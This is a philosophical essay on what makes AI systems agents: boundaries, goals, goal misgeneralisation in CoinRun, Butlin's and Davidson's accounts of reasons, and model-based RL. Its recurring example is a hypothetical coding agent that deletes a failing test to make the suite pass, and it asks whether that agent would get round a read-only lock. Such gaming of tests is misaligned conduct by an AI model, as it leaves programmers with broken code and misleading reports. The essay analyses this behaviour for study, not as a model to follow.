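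To explain what it means to be the source of an action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The wall moves, but the energy comes from the ball. To make such judgements precise, they turn to a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. Someone has to choose the variables for the model, and in some cases one plausible choice reveals an agent and another does not.

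Goals raise a different difficulty, because one can attribute a goal to anything. One could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck on one setting has the goal of giving that setting. A similar problem arises in the mathematics of RL. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so any system maximises reward. Researchers need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as a preference for simple explanations, or Dennett's test of whether it is useful to treat the system as having a goal.

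Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. The household thermostat adapts if any change of output in response to input is enough. If only a change in the rule counts, it doesn't adapt, because it follows the same rule every day. Abel and colleagues make the same point about every policy in reinforcement learning.

### Whether relativity makes agency arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to choose one, and a sceptic can find support in that wording. If a rock counts as an agent in one frame and a robot doesn't in another, calling something an agent seems to report only what the speaker had already decided.

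The best reply is an analogy with reference frames in physics. A passenger walking forward through a train might move at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. Her speed depends on the frame, but it is not arbitrary. Similarly, once an engineer has fixed the boundary of the can-collecting robot and decided what counts as adapting, she can test whether the robot adapts, and her guess may be wrong. The engineer's purpose also limits her choice of frame. If she wants to make the gripper move smoothly, for example, it doesn't help to study an agent that only chooses when to recharge.

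But the comparison with physics is incomplete. Physicists have equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's, so the two can agree they have described the same walk. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a rigorous definition of frames to later work.

A realist, who thinks that facts about agency don't depend on anyone's frame, can also object that deciding what a word means is different from discovering that something is relative. Whether a whale is a fish depends on whether "fish" covers everything that swims in the sea, but this doesn't make the whale's anatomy relative to a frame. Similarly, "changes its output" and "changes its rule" name different properties, and the thermostat has the first but not the second, regardless of the observer's frame. Abel and colleagues expect frame-dependence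 to remain however disputes over definitions are settled, but their examples of goals and adaptivity give little support for this.

Their case about boundaries is better, because two people could agree on the meaning of every word and still draw different lines. The realist can still say that the stick moves only as the person moves it, and that the same person acts through the same central capacities whether or not we count the stick as part of the agent. This seems right for people and for many animals, where the uncertainty is mostly at the edges. It helps less with software, unless someone can show that a program also has such central capacities.

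### What deleted the test

The coding agent deleted the failing test, but the "it" in "it deleted the test" could refer to at least four things. One is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any text. A company can run the same weights for thousands of customers at once, so if the weights are the agent, the agent that deleted this test may have been properly repairing somebody else's software at the same moment. The separate runs normally exchange no information, so nothing coordinates them as Burge's criterion requires. The sentence makes better sense as a claim about a tendency, namely that given a text like this one, these weights make a request to delete the test fairly likely. A developer needs to know about that tendency when deciding whether to retrain the model.

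Even the tendency depends on where the boundary is drawn, because a separate step, usually involving a random number generator, picks each token from the model's probabilities. Abel and colleagues mention that one could draw an RL agent's boundary to include such a generator. Suppose the model gave the deletion a 3% chance. If the generator is inside the boundary, the agent selected the deletion, but if it is outside, the agent supplied the odds and its environment produced the choice.

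Another candidate is one running instance of the model. The instance produced the request to delete the test, and an ordinary program carried it out. By Sutton and Barto's boundary, the request was the action and the deletion was its effect on the environment. The sentence can still be true. A person who alerts a burglar by flipping a light switch has alerted him, even though this also required the wiring and the lamp. If the instance acts at all, it can have deleted the test in the same way.

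But it isn't obvious what counts as one instance. The program calls the model again after each tool result, and successive calls may run on different machines. If each call is a separate instance, the instance that deleted the test was not the one that had twice failed to repair the code. To get a single agent that tried, failed and then gave up on the repair, we have to join the calls, and the main link between them is the text passed from each call to the next.

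That is a reason to count the model together with its tools and memory as the agent. The deletion is then this larger system's own behaviour rather than a distant effect, and Frankfurt's test can be applied to it. The system tried two repairs and changed its approach when they failed. We could further test whether it is ready to compensate by making the test file read-only and seeing whether it finds a way round the lock. If it did, its behaviour would be purposive, but so is the dilation of a pupil, and we would still have to ask whether the mechanism behind the behaviour counts as the agent's own.

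Burge's criterion gives a partial answer. In the usual design, every tool request comes from the model, which uses the results of earlier requests to choose the next one, so the model resembles a central capacity that coordinates the rest. Other events bypass the model, as when the surrounding program automatically cuts the oldest part of a text that has grown too long. By this criterion, deleting the test would be something the system did, while losing its early notes would be something that happened to it. Philosophers look for this kind of contrast, although Wong's warning about learned outputs and glitches applies here too. Burge was also writing about organisms, and extending his criterion to software is a further step.

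Widening the boundary again would include the programmer. Wong asks whether a chatbot is more like a personal assistant or a hammer. If the coding agent is like a hammer, the programmer used it to delete her own test. Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car because he is in a position to intervene, even if he never does. The programmer is in a similar position if the program shows her each command and waits for approval, so the deletion may well be under her guidance, but she is not in that position if she starts the agent and goes to lunch.

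The last candidate is the character the system presents, the helpful assistant who explains that the test is out of date. One might object that a character can no more delete a real file than Hamlet can kill a member of the audience. A follower of Dennett could answer that the character is a stable pattern in what the system does, including what it does to files, and that we track such patterns when we ascribe beliefs and desires.

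This choice changes what counts as the same agent. If the supplier replaces the model overnight but keeps the assistant's name and manner, the programmer is still dealing with the same character. If she instructs the old model to play a severe code reviewer, she gets a different character from the same weights. On this reading, "it deleted the test" is a claim about the assistant she has been dealing with. She can reasonably treat the deletion as a reason to doubt the assistant's later promises about her tests, but only as long as the new model behaves like the old one.

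## Goals and where they come from

Even if we settle that the model, together with its tools and memory, deleted the failing test, we still don't know what it deleted the test for. This is partly because "the agent's goal" can mean several things. It can mean the designers' aim for the system, the reward that a program computes during training, or the outcome that the trained policy steers towards, which we can call its learned goal.

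Developers might train the coding agent by RL, with a reward of 1 whenever a project's whole test suite passes. They want working software, but a computer can check much more easily whether tests pass than whether software works. A policy can earn this reward by repairing faults or, unless the developers penalise deletions, by deleting failing tests. The learned goal may differ from both the developers' aim and the reward. If passing suites always print a green line in training, the policy might steer towards green lines, and the developers might not notice until someone uses it on a project that prints green lines for something else.

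### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues present what they describe as the first experiments to demonstrate a gap between the reward and the learned goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always stood beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

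They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in new surroundings. Their formal definition has two parts. The policy must earn little reward in the new environment, and its trajectories $\tau$ (the sequences of states and actions it produces) must on average satisfy

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the behaviour if the policy is optimising some reward function, and the right-hand side is its probability if the policy is a device that optimises nothing. An agent that blundered about would also earn little reward, but its behaviour would give us no reason to think it was optimising anything.

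Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) showed why counting coins can mislead. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent heading right runs into many coins by accident, and the small difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava.

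The agent's exact goal is harder to identify. Its behaviour fits both "move right" and "move towards a tall, left-facing wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first description. They also found that the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, had learned a location. Behaviour that appears to pursue one goal therefore need not come from a single goal inside the system.

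Langosco and colleagues treat the reward and the designers' aim as one thing, but one of their maze experiments shows that these can differ too. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers meant it to seek lines or yellow objects. The training reward doesn't settle this, because the rewarded object in every training maze was both yellow and a line.

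### Butlin on functions and goals

So far we have assumed that a trained policy has a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what a system needs in order to have one. A heart can pump well or badly, so there is a standard for its activity. There is no such standard for a glacier sliding downhill. Neither is an agent, though. The heart has a function but no goal, and Butlin asks how functions and goals differ.

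He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. For example, a bird may learn to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. On Dretske's theory, an output is an action if it comes from an internal state that correlates with some feature of the environment, and if the system learned to produce the output in that state partly because of the correlation. Dretske says that the bird's state has then become a belief that red pellets are there, and that the bird pecks because of what it believes.

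Dretske's learning requirement excludes thermostats, since their makers wired in the connection. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why evolution or design couldn't establish the connection just as well. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to reply only that thermostats and plants would otherwise count. He grants the requirement anyway, because his own objection is that Dretske's theory still includes too much.

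His counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In training, AlexNet receives a picture, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories, then receives the correct label. An algorithm adjusts the network to bring its answer closer to the label. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas and causes the output "panda". Training has preserved this link because of the correlation, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. It performs a function, as the heart does, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

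AlexNet is a product of supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and outputs have no effect on which input comes next. RL differs on both points. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

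$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, $s'$ is the new state, and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there.

Suppose a game begins at the foot of a ladder. Picking up an apple there earns 1 point and ends the game. Climbing earns nothing, but taking the jewel at the top earns 10 points and also ends the game. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let the system correct each error in full. The first time the system takes the jewel, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for taking the jewel rises to 10. The next time it climbs, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for climbing rises to 9. Its estimate for picking up the apple never exceeds 1, so it comes to prefer climbing.

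It now climbs because of what climbing leads to, and Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his account, an agent must respond differently to different inputs, at least partly because it has learned to. The process that produced these responses must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it draws on information about how outputs affect later inputs and has the function of promoting some form of feedback over a whole episode. DQN meets these conditions, but AlexNet does not.

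On this account, a program that plans a route on a map supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally isn't one either, because pulling a lever leaves its situation unchanged. DQN remains an agent after its developers switch off learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train another network to copy it. The copy behaves just like DQN but is not an agent, because instrumental value played a part only in producing its training data.

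Butlin gives history this importance because of how biologists and philosophers explain functions. On a mainstream view, the heart's function is to pump because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping of earlier hearts. Butlin extends this view to learning, so that a feature of a network gains a function when it persists because of its effects. In reinforcement learning, we can also explain the whole system's outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode. He argues that this is what it takes for the whole system to have a goal.

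Butlin's account ties a system's goal to the reward in its training rather than to the goal it learned. The CoinRun agent's habits persisted because they led to the coin, so on the most natural reading of Butlin, it was pursuing coins and failed when it ran past one. Langosco and colleagues would say that it competently pursued something else. The two descriptions need not conflict, since Butlin says he isn't defining goal-directed behaviour in animals or what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. But only the learned goal predicts where the agent will go next. Training history also can't settle whether an agent trained to reach a yellow line has the goal of reaching yellow things or reaching lines, because both had always led to the same reward.

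### Language models with both kinds of training

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token of existing text. Butlin regards this training as close to supervised learning and denies that it produces an agent. The model's predictions during training don't affect which text it receives next, so it cannot learn to produce one token for the sake of what follows. But when people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, which makes it look more like an agent than its training warrants.

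Developers usually continue training with RL. Butlin mentions this but doesn't say explicitly whether the resulting models qualify, and his criterion settles the question only once we decide what counts as an output. Suppose a model writes an answer of 200 tokens and receives a single reward, based on how people rate such answers. If each token is an output, the model qualifies, because each token changes the input for the next and training can favour an early token that leads to a better answer. If the whole answer is one output and the next question has nothing to do with it, the model is like the system with the slot machines and does not qualify. We can choose where one output ends and the next begins, much as we can choose where to draw an agent's boundary.

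The coding agent is an easier case if its developers trained it by RL on long tasks. During that training, each command changed what the model read next, and the reward depended on many commands together. Such a system acts, on Butlin's account, at least where this training explains its behavior. So the deletion may be an action even if the sentence about an out-of-date test comes more from the model's training to predict human text.

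However, developers also make something very like Butlin's copy by training a smaller model to predict worked solutions that a large one generated. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that the company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 chains of reasoning for this purpose. On Butlin's theory, two coding agents could therefore delete the same test after writing the same sentence, and only one of them would have acted. This is a serious problem for the theory, because the difference would not help the programmer predict what either agent will do. Butlin may be able to reduce the problem, since he allows that a chatbot built on a language model could act instrumentally if it predicted the effects of its replies, evaluated them and chose accordingly. A copy that worked out the consequences of its commands as it went along might qualify in the same way.

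### Norms from a system's own survival

Butlin sets aside accounts of minimal agency that start from biology. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin one such account with a rough description that most definitions share: an agent is a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms. They ask what would make each part of this description true of a system independently of any observer.

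Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must first be a system that defines its own boundary, as a cell does when it produces its membrane. They call this condition individuality. They think a robot counts as one thing because of its mechanical construction and its designer's purposes, much as a table, a lamp and a pen form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

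The system must also be the source of what it does, a condition Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. It need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, takes most of its energy from the wind and still steers with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues also doubt that statistical measures of influence are enough to identify the source, and suggest instead that the agent as a whole modulates its exchanges with the environment.

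Their remaining condition, normativity, concerns goals directly. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs nutrients to keep rebuilding itself, and some other chemicals would destroy it. So sugar is good for the bacterium and those chemicals are bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an intrinsic goal "to be". In the full definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and so helps to sustain itself.

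It is unclear whether only living things can meet this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to require metabolism. But Barandiaran and colleagues write that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms, and Tomczyk points out that being alive is not among the three conditions. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

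The account needs to be extended to cover people, because a hunger striker succeeds at something that threatens her survival. Barandiaran and Almendros extend it by treating a person as a network of habits as well as a living body. The network lasts only as long as she keeps exercising the habits, so she has an identity to maintain beyond her body. On this view, a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining his identity as a philosopher.

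### Language models by this standard

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They concede that someone who defines the mind as information processing can comfortably count LLMs as agents, so their contrary verdict depends on accepting an account of agency that starts from self-maintenance.

By that account, LLMs fail on individuality because people, not their own activity, build and maintain them. As with the deleted test, it is unclear which thing would be the individual. LLMs also fail on normativity, because people shaped the model from outside with an error measure they chose, and nothing the model does puts its own existence at risk. The model's text looks purposeful because the people who wrote the training texts had purposes.

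LLMs only partly fail the test of interactional asymmetry. An LLM keeps no internal trace of having responded to a prompt, but its output feeds back into its input, and with tools and memory it can rewrite much of the text that determines its next step. For example, the coding agent's second attempt at a repair depended partly on what it had done in its first.

The weakest claim in this case is that LLMs never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. Their claim that nothing is at stake for the system is stronger. If the coding agent deletes the wrong file, the programmer suffers the loss, and the agent can continue as before.

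We can imagine removing that difference. If a coding agent had a bank account and charged for repairs, and its server shut it down when it couldn't pay the bill, its success would affect whether it continued to exist. It might then regulate its dealings with customers accordingly. People would still have made the hardware, trained the model and decided that an unpaid bill means shutdown. But the goal of paying the bill could be the agent's own, just as getting sugar is a bacterium's own goal even though it did not choose to need sugar.

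### Goals that people assign

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the origin of the goal does matter. She describes a program that monitors its users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. Overestimating makes sense if the purpose is to encourage people to seek help, and that purpose is the designers'. The program can set sub-goals, such as responding to a particular warning sign, but only to serve a goal that people gave it. Popa is still willing to ascribe minimal agency to such a program. She adopts Barandiaran and colleagues' rough description of an agent, but not their requirement that the norms come from the system itself.

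One reply is that people don't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave them a desire for food and company, and their upbringing gave them many others. Popa answers that natural selection has no purposes, so an animal's traits only look designed for a purpose, while AI systems really do have designers. Her answer works for evolution but not for upbringing. A couple who own a bakery may raise their daughter to want to take it over, as deliberately as any software company designs its systems, and if she grows up wanting it, the goal is hers as well as theirs.

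So an assigned goal can still become the agent's own. The daughter can weigh the bakery against other things she cares about and give it up if they matter more. Some philosophers would add that she must endorse her wish to run it. But the reply does not show that any program has made its goals its own in this way.

Goal misgeneralisation poses a different problem for Popa, because nobody assigned the CoinRun agent the goal of moving right. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Popa could call this a failure to serve the designers' goal, as she does when an imaginary Mars rover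 falls into a hole. That may be enough for her main concern, which is who should answer for what AI systems do, but the designers' goal doesn't explain why the agent went after the spare keys.

Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. We still count love as a person's own goal, even though natural selection favoured something else. But departing from a designer's aim isn't enough to give a system goals of its own, since a thermostat that jams in the "on" position also departs from its maker's aim and is merely broken.

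### What would make a goal the system's own

A criterion for a system's own goals would have to specify when the system fails by its own standard. If its goal is simply whatever it ends up doing, even the jammed thermostat succeeds. Butlin can say that an agent fails when it misses the kind of reward that shaped it, and Barandiaran and colleagues can say that it fails when it undermines its own existence. The goal learned in CoinRun needs a standard too. An agent that heads right and falls into lava has presumably failed by the standard of its learned goal, but we can say so only because we have inferred the goal "move right" from the rest of its behaviour.

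The criterion would also have to assign the goal to the whole system. Finding something like a goal in one component is not enough, because the heart's function belongs to the heart, and the actor and the critic in CoinRun had learned different things. The criterion would have to allow for goals that came from other people, as the baker's daughter's did, and specify what must happen before such a goal belongs to the one who pursues it.

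We could first look for the coding agent's learned goal by varying its situation. If it stops deleting tests in a project where a missing test makes the suite fail, the goal of a passing suite explains its deletions better than a habit of deleting does. Next, the programmer could tell it to leave failing tests alone. If it obeys, the passing suite was probably only a sub-goal of following instructions. Much of an employee's work is similar. A cook makes soup because the chef ordered it, but he takes orders because of his own goals, such as earning a living. To explain why the coding agent follows instructions, Butlin could point to the reward in its training, and Popa to the aims of the company that built it. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that it has no goal of its own.

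## Acting for a reason

Even if we knew that the coding agent's goal was to make the test suite pass, we would not know its reason for deleting the test. Just before deleting it, the agent wrote that the test was out of date, which is a good reason to delete a test. Deleting it was also the quickest way to make the suite pass, which is a worse reason. The agent might have acted on either reason or on neither.

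The same difficulty arises with people, since someone can have two good reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Davidson's 1963 argument that reasons are causes depends on this fact.

### Davidson's "because"

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints the 1963 article, uses "primary reason" to mean a pro attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing whims. They need not be judgements about what is worth doing. A man may long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea. The belief must concern the action under the right description, so the woman's wish for light is her reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the burglar.

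A primary reason shows what the agent saw in the action. Many philosophers of the time thought a reason could do no more than this. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the view that prevailed then, even this sentence does not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson argued against, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden held that we explain the movement by redescribing it as signalling, which relates it to roads, turnings and traffic rules.

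Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he thought this left something out. The driver may know that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm for another reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get both at Gus's barbershop. Either desire would make the trip reasonable, but Larry goes for the haircut. Davidson would explain that Larry's desire for a haircut, together with his belief that he can get one at Gus's, causes him to go, and his desire for cream soda does not.

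Melden argued that reasons could not be causes, because a cause and its effect must be logically independent and nobody counts as intentionally signalling without wanting or intending to signal. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate things.

Philosophers who reject causal explanations of action have since offered another way to pick out Larry's reason. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted dull, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This is a good way to find out someone's reason, but it fails if Larry went for the haircut and would have gone for the soda had he not needed one. He would have gone either way, so the test wrongly rules out the haircut as his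 reason. The test also doesn't explain what makes the claims about Mary true, and the obvious candidate is a causal difference between her two desires.

### The climber who lets go

A decade later, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his hand to open, and they would have made letting go reasonable from his point of view, but he did not let go on purpose.

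Philosophers call this basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong before the person has done anything. In consequential deviance the person does act, but the result comes about in the wrong way. Davidson borrowed an example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. Requiring the result to come about roughly as the man planned handles this case fairly well, but it doesn't help with the climber, who was not carrying out a plan.

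Davidson considered requiring that the climber's belief and desire first cause a further desire to loosen his hold, but that desire could unnerve him too. He wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, and he did not claim to have a complete definition of intentional action. Others have been more hopeful that the right way can be spelled out.

One proposal is that the intention must be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nervousness in between. But something always comes between an intention and the movement of a hand, even if only signals in the motor nerves, so the proposal needs a way to tell which intermediaries are harmless.

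Another proposal requires the movement to be sensitive to what the task demands. A climber letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently if the rope had been sticky. If he had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips, he would have done something else. The frightened climber's hand would have slipped in the same way in both cases.

A third repair draws on Frankfurt's idea of guidance and requires the desire to keep guiding the movement after starting it. The climber's desire fails this test because it has no further control over his hand once he panics. Di Nucci uses such cases to argue against the causal theory. He claims that examples of deviance convince us because the person lacks control, so we should explain action by control and stop requiring mental causes with a particular content. But a guiding process corrects a movement towards a goal, and a person's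 desire or intention usually sets that goal, so it is hard to see how an account of control could leave out desires and intentions.

These repairs also need to address the role of content. Brewer observes that the climber lets go partly because of this belief and desire, but that the reason-giving relation between them and the action is causally irrelevant. Requiring that the content make some difference is not enough, because it does make one here. A wish to hold on more tightly would not have frightened the climber. The climber's grip loosened because the thought was horrifying, not because it counted in favour of letting go.

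### A faulty clean-up script

We can construct the same kind of case for the coding agent. Suppose it saves its reasoning to a log file as it works. It is writing at length about whether to delete the failing test, and is about to request the deletion, when the log fills the disk. This triggers a clean-up script meant to remove old logs, but a bug in the script causes it to delete the test file.

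The agent's reasoning caused the script to delete the file that the agent was about to delete, but only the length of the reasoning mattered. If the agent had written equally long arguments for keeping the file, the script would have deleted it anyway. The deletion was also insensitive to the task, because a note in the project folder saying "do not remove" might have stopped the agent but would have made no difference to the script.

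Unlike the climber's friends, an engineer can check this directly. She can restore the disk, replace the reasoning with other text of the same length, and run everything again. So deviant causation is less mysterious in a program than in a person, at least when the fault lies outside the model. But ruling out deviance shows only that the system's states caused the output in the right way, not that those states were reasons.

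### Two ways to learn what to do

Whether an artificial system can have anything like a reason may depend on how it chooses its actions. In model-free RL, the system learns by trial and error which actions tend to bring reward, and it stores what it learns as a value for each action or as a policy. It has no model for predicting what an action will lead to. DQN, the Atari player from Butlin's account of goals, is model-free. The method works well when experience is easy to gather, as it is in a video game.

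In model-based RL, the system also has a model of its environment, which predicts the next state and the reward for each action. It may learn this model or be given it by its designers, as a Go program can be given the rules. The system can then choose an action by forward search, which means using the model to simulate several courses of action, adding up the predicted rewards for each and taking the first step of the course with the highest total. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) describes action selection in reinforcement learning generally as maximising expected reward in the light of a predictive world model, but that description fits only the model-based kind. Many systems combine the two methods.

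The difference shows when rewards change. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. Corridor A leads, several steps later, to a kitchen, where a delivery earns 10 points. Corridor B leads to an office, where a delivery earns 6. After long training, the robot always chooses A. Then the kitchen closes, and a delivery there earns nothing.

A model-based robot has separate records of where each corridor leads and what a delivery at each place is worth. If someone changes the kitchen's recorded value from 10 to 0, the robot compares 0 with 6 in its next search and immediately takes corridor B.

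A model-free robot has only a value for each corridor, 10 for A and 6 for B. It has no record of the kitchen that anyone could correct, so it has to learn from its own disappointing trips. After each trip down A, it adjusts the value by the rule

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (R - V)$$

where $V$ is the current value, $R$ is the reward for the trip and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how much a single trip counts. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Since $R$ is now 0, each trip removes a tenth of the value. It falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, and after the fifth trip to 5.90. Only then is it lower than B's value of 6, so the robot visits the closed kitchen five times before it changes course. If its developers had switched off learning when they installed it, it would go to the kitchen forever.

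The comparison is a little unfair, because someone told the model-based robot about the closure. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* stresses that a model-based agent, as the paper uses the term, cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical cases and has to learn about rewards by observing them. Such a robot might still come across the closed kitchen on another errand. It could then lower its value for the kitchen and avoid corridor A the next time it reached the junction, without having made a wasted trip down it.

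### Rats that no longer want the pellets

Psychologists use the same idea to find out whether an animal acts to bring about an outcome. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and let the rats eat pellets freely. Afterwards they injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and these rats came to refuse the pellets. The pellets had lost their value for them, but no rat had pressed the lever and then felt sick.

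Finally, the experimenters put the lever back but disconnected it, so that pressing produced nothing. This was essential because if pellets had still appeared, the rats could have learned from each unpleasant pellet to press less, much as the model-free robot learns from each wasted trip. Without pellets, a rat could only draw on what it already knew. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start of the test. The natural explanation is that they combined their knowledge that the lever produced pellets with what they had learned separately about the pellets.

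In a further study in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in rats that had earned them with 100 presses, but had little effect on rats that had pressed 500 times. Psychologists describe the first group's behaviour as goal-directed and the second group's as habitual. The two groups resemble the two robots. Butlin notes that researchers now widely use concepts from reinforcement learning to explain how humans and other animals learn values and select actions.

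A devaluation test can mislead when training has already covered the change. Suppose a lamp at the junction lights up whenever the kitchen is closed, and the model-free robot has trained with the lamp both on and off. It will have learned a low value for corridor A when the lamp is on, so it will take corridor B at once, without a model or search. This is a particular problem for LLM agents. Suppose we told the coding agent that the programmer's release system now rejects any project with fewer than forty tests, and it immediately stopped deleting tests. That would suggest that the outcome mattered to its choice, but the agent could also have learned the response from its training text, which probably contained thousands of similar warnings followed by suitable changes of plan.

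### Butlin on forward search

Computer scientists sometimes use the word "reason" freely. *Agency from a causal perspective*, in discussing adaptation, states that goal-directed agents "do things for reasons". Butlin (2023) makes the philosophical case for such language in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He assumes that agency takes a range of forms. In his view, artificial RL systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and those that use a model of the environment for forward search are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

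Davidson's primary reason, which pairs a pro attitude with a belief about an action, helps to show why forward search might matter so much. The model-based robot has one record that corridor A leads to the kitchen and another that a delivery there is worth 10 points. The first resembles the belief and the second the pro attitude. Neither record supports choosing corridor A without the other, and changing either one changes the choice as it should. The model-free robot has a single number in which the two can't be distinguished. It can meet Dretske's criterion for action, because its past learning explains its response, but it has nothing that corresponds to the pair of belief and pro attitude.

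Davidson also noticed that someone can want a result, believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, and still not act, because he never combines the desire and the belief. Forward search does combine the robot's two records, and the robot turns down corridor A because of what they jointly support. The climber lacked this connection. If the search drained the battery and the steering jammed to the left, towards corridor A, the turn would be another deviant case.

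*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives models an even larger role, treating the ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency in both natural and artificial systems. This would exclude the model-free robot, and presumably also a creature guided only by habit. Butlin's position seems better, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit is still doing something, even if it no longer wants what the lever used to deliver.

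### Using a representation and taking it as a reason

A critic could accept everything said about the robot's records and still deny that they are reasons for the robot. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable, and describes only the second kind as "done for reasons". Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may simply start running. Her running has a purpose, and there are good reasons for it, but she may have no view about whether she is trying to reach the bus before it leaves or hoping that the driver will see her and wait. Butterfill thinks that rats and dogs always act in this way, responding to reasons but never knowingly.

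By this standard the model-based robot doesn't act for reasons. Its record of the kitchen affects which way it turns, but nothing in the robot represents that record as counting in favour of turning that way. If a programmer reversed a sign in the code so that the robot picked the option with the lowest value, it would go to the closed kitchen every time. Nothing in it would detect a conflict between its records and its choice, whereas a person who kept choosing what she thought was the worse option could at least wonder what she was doing. The robot's numbers could also be described as costs, in which case it is still pursuing what it wants. If nothing about the robot favours one description over the other, that supports Butterfill.

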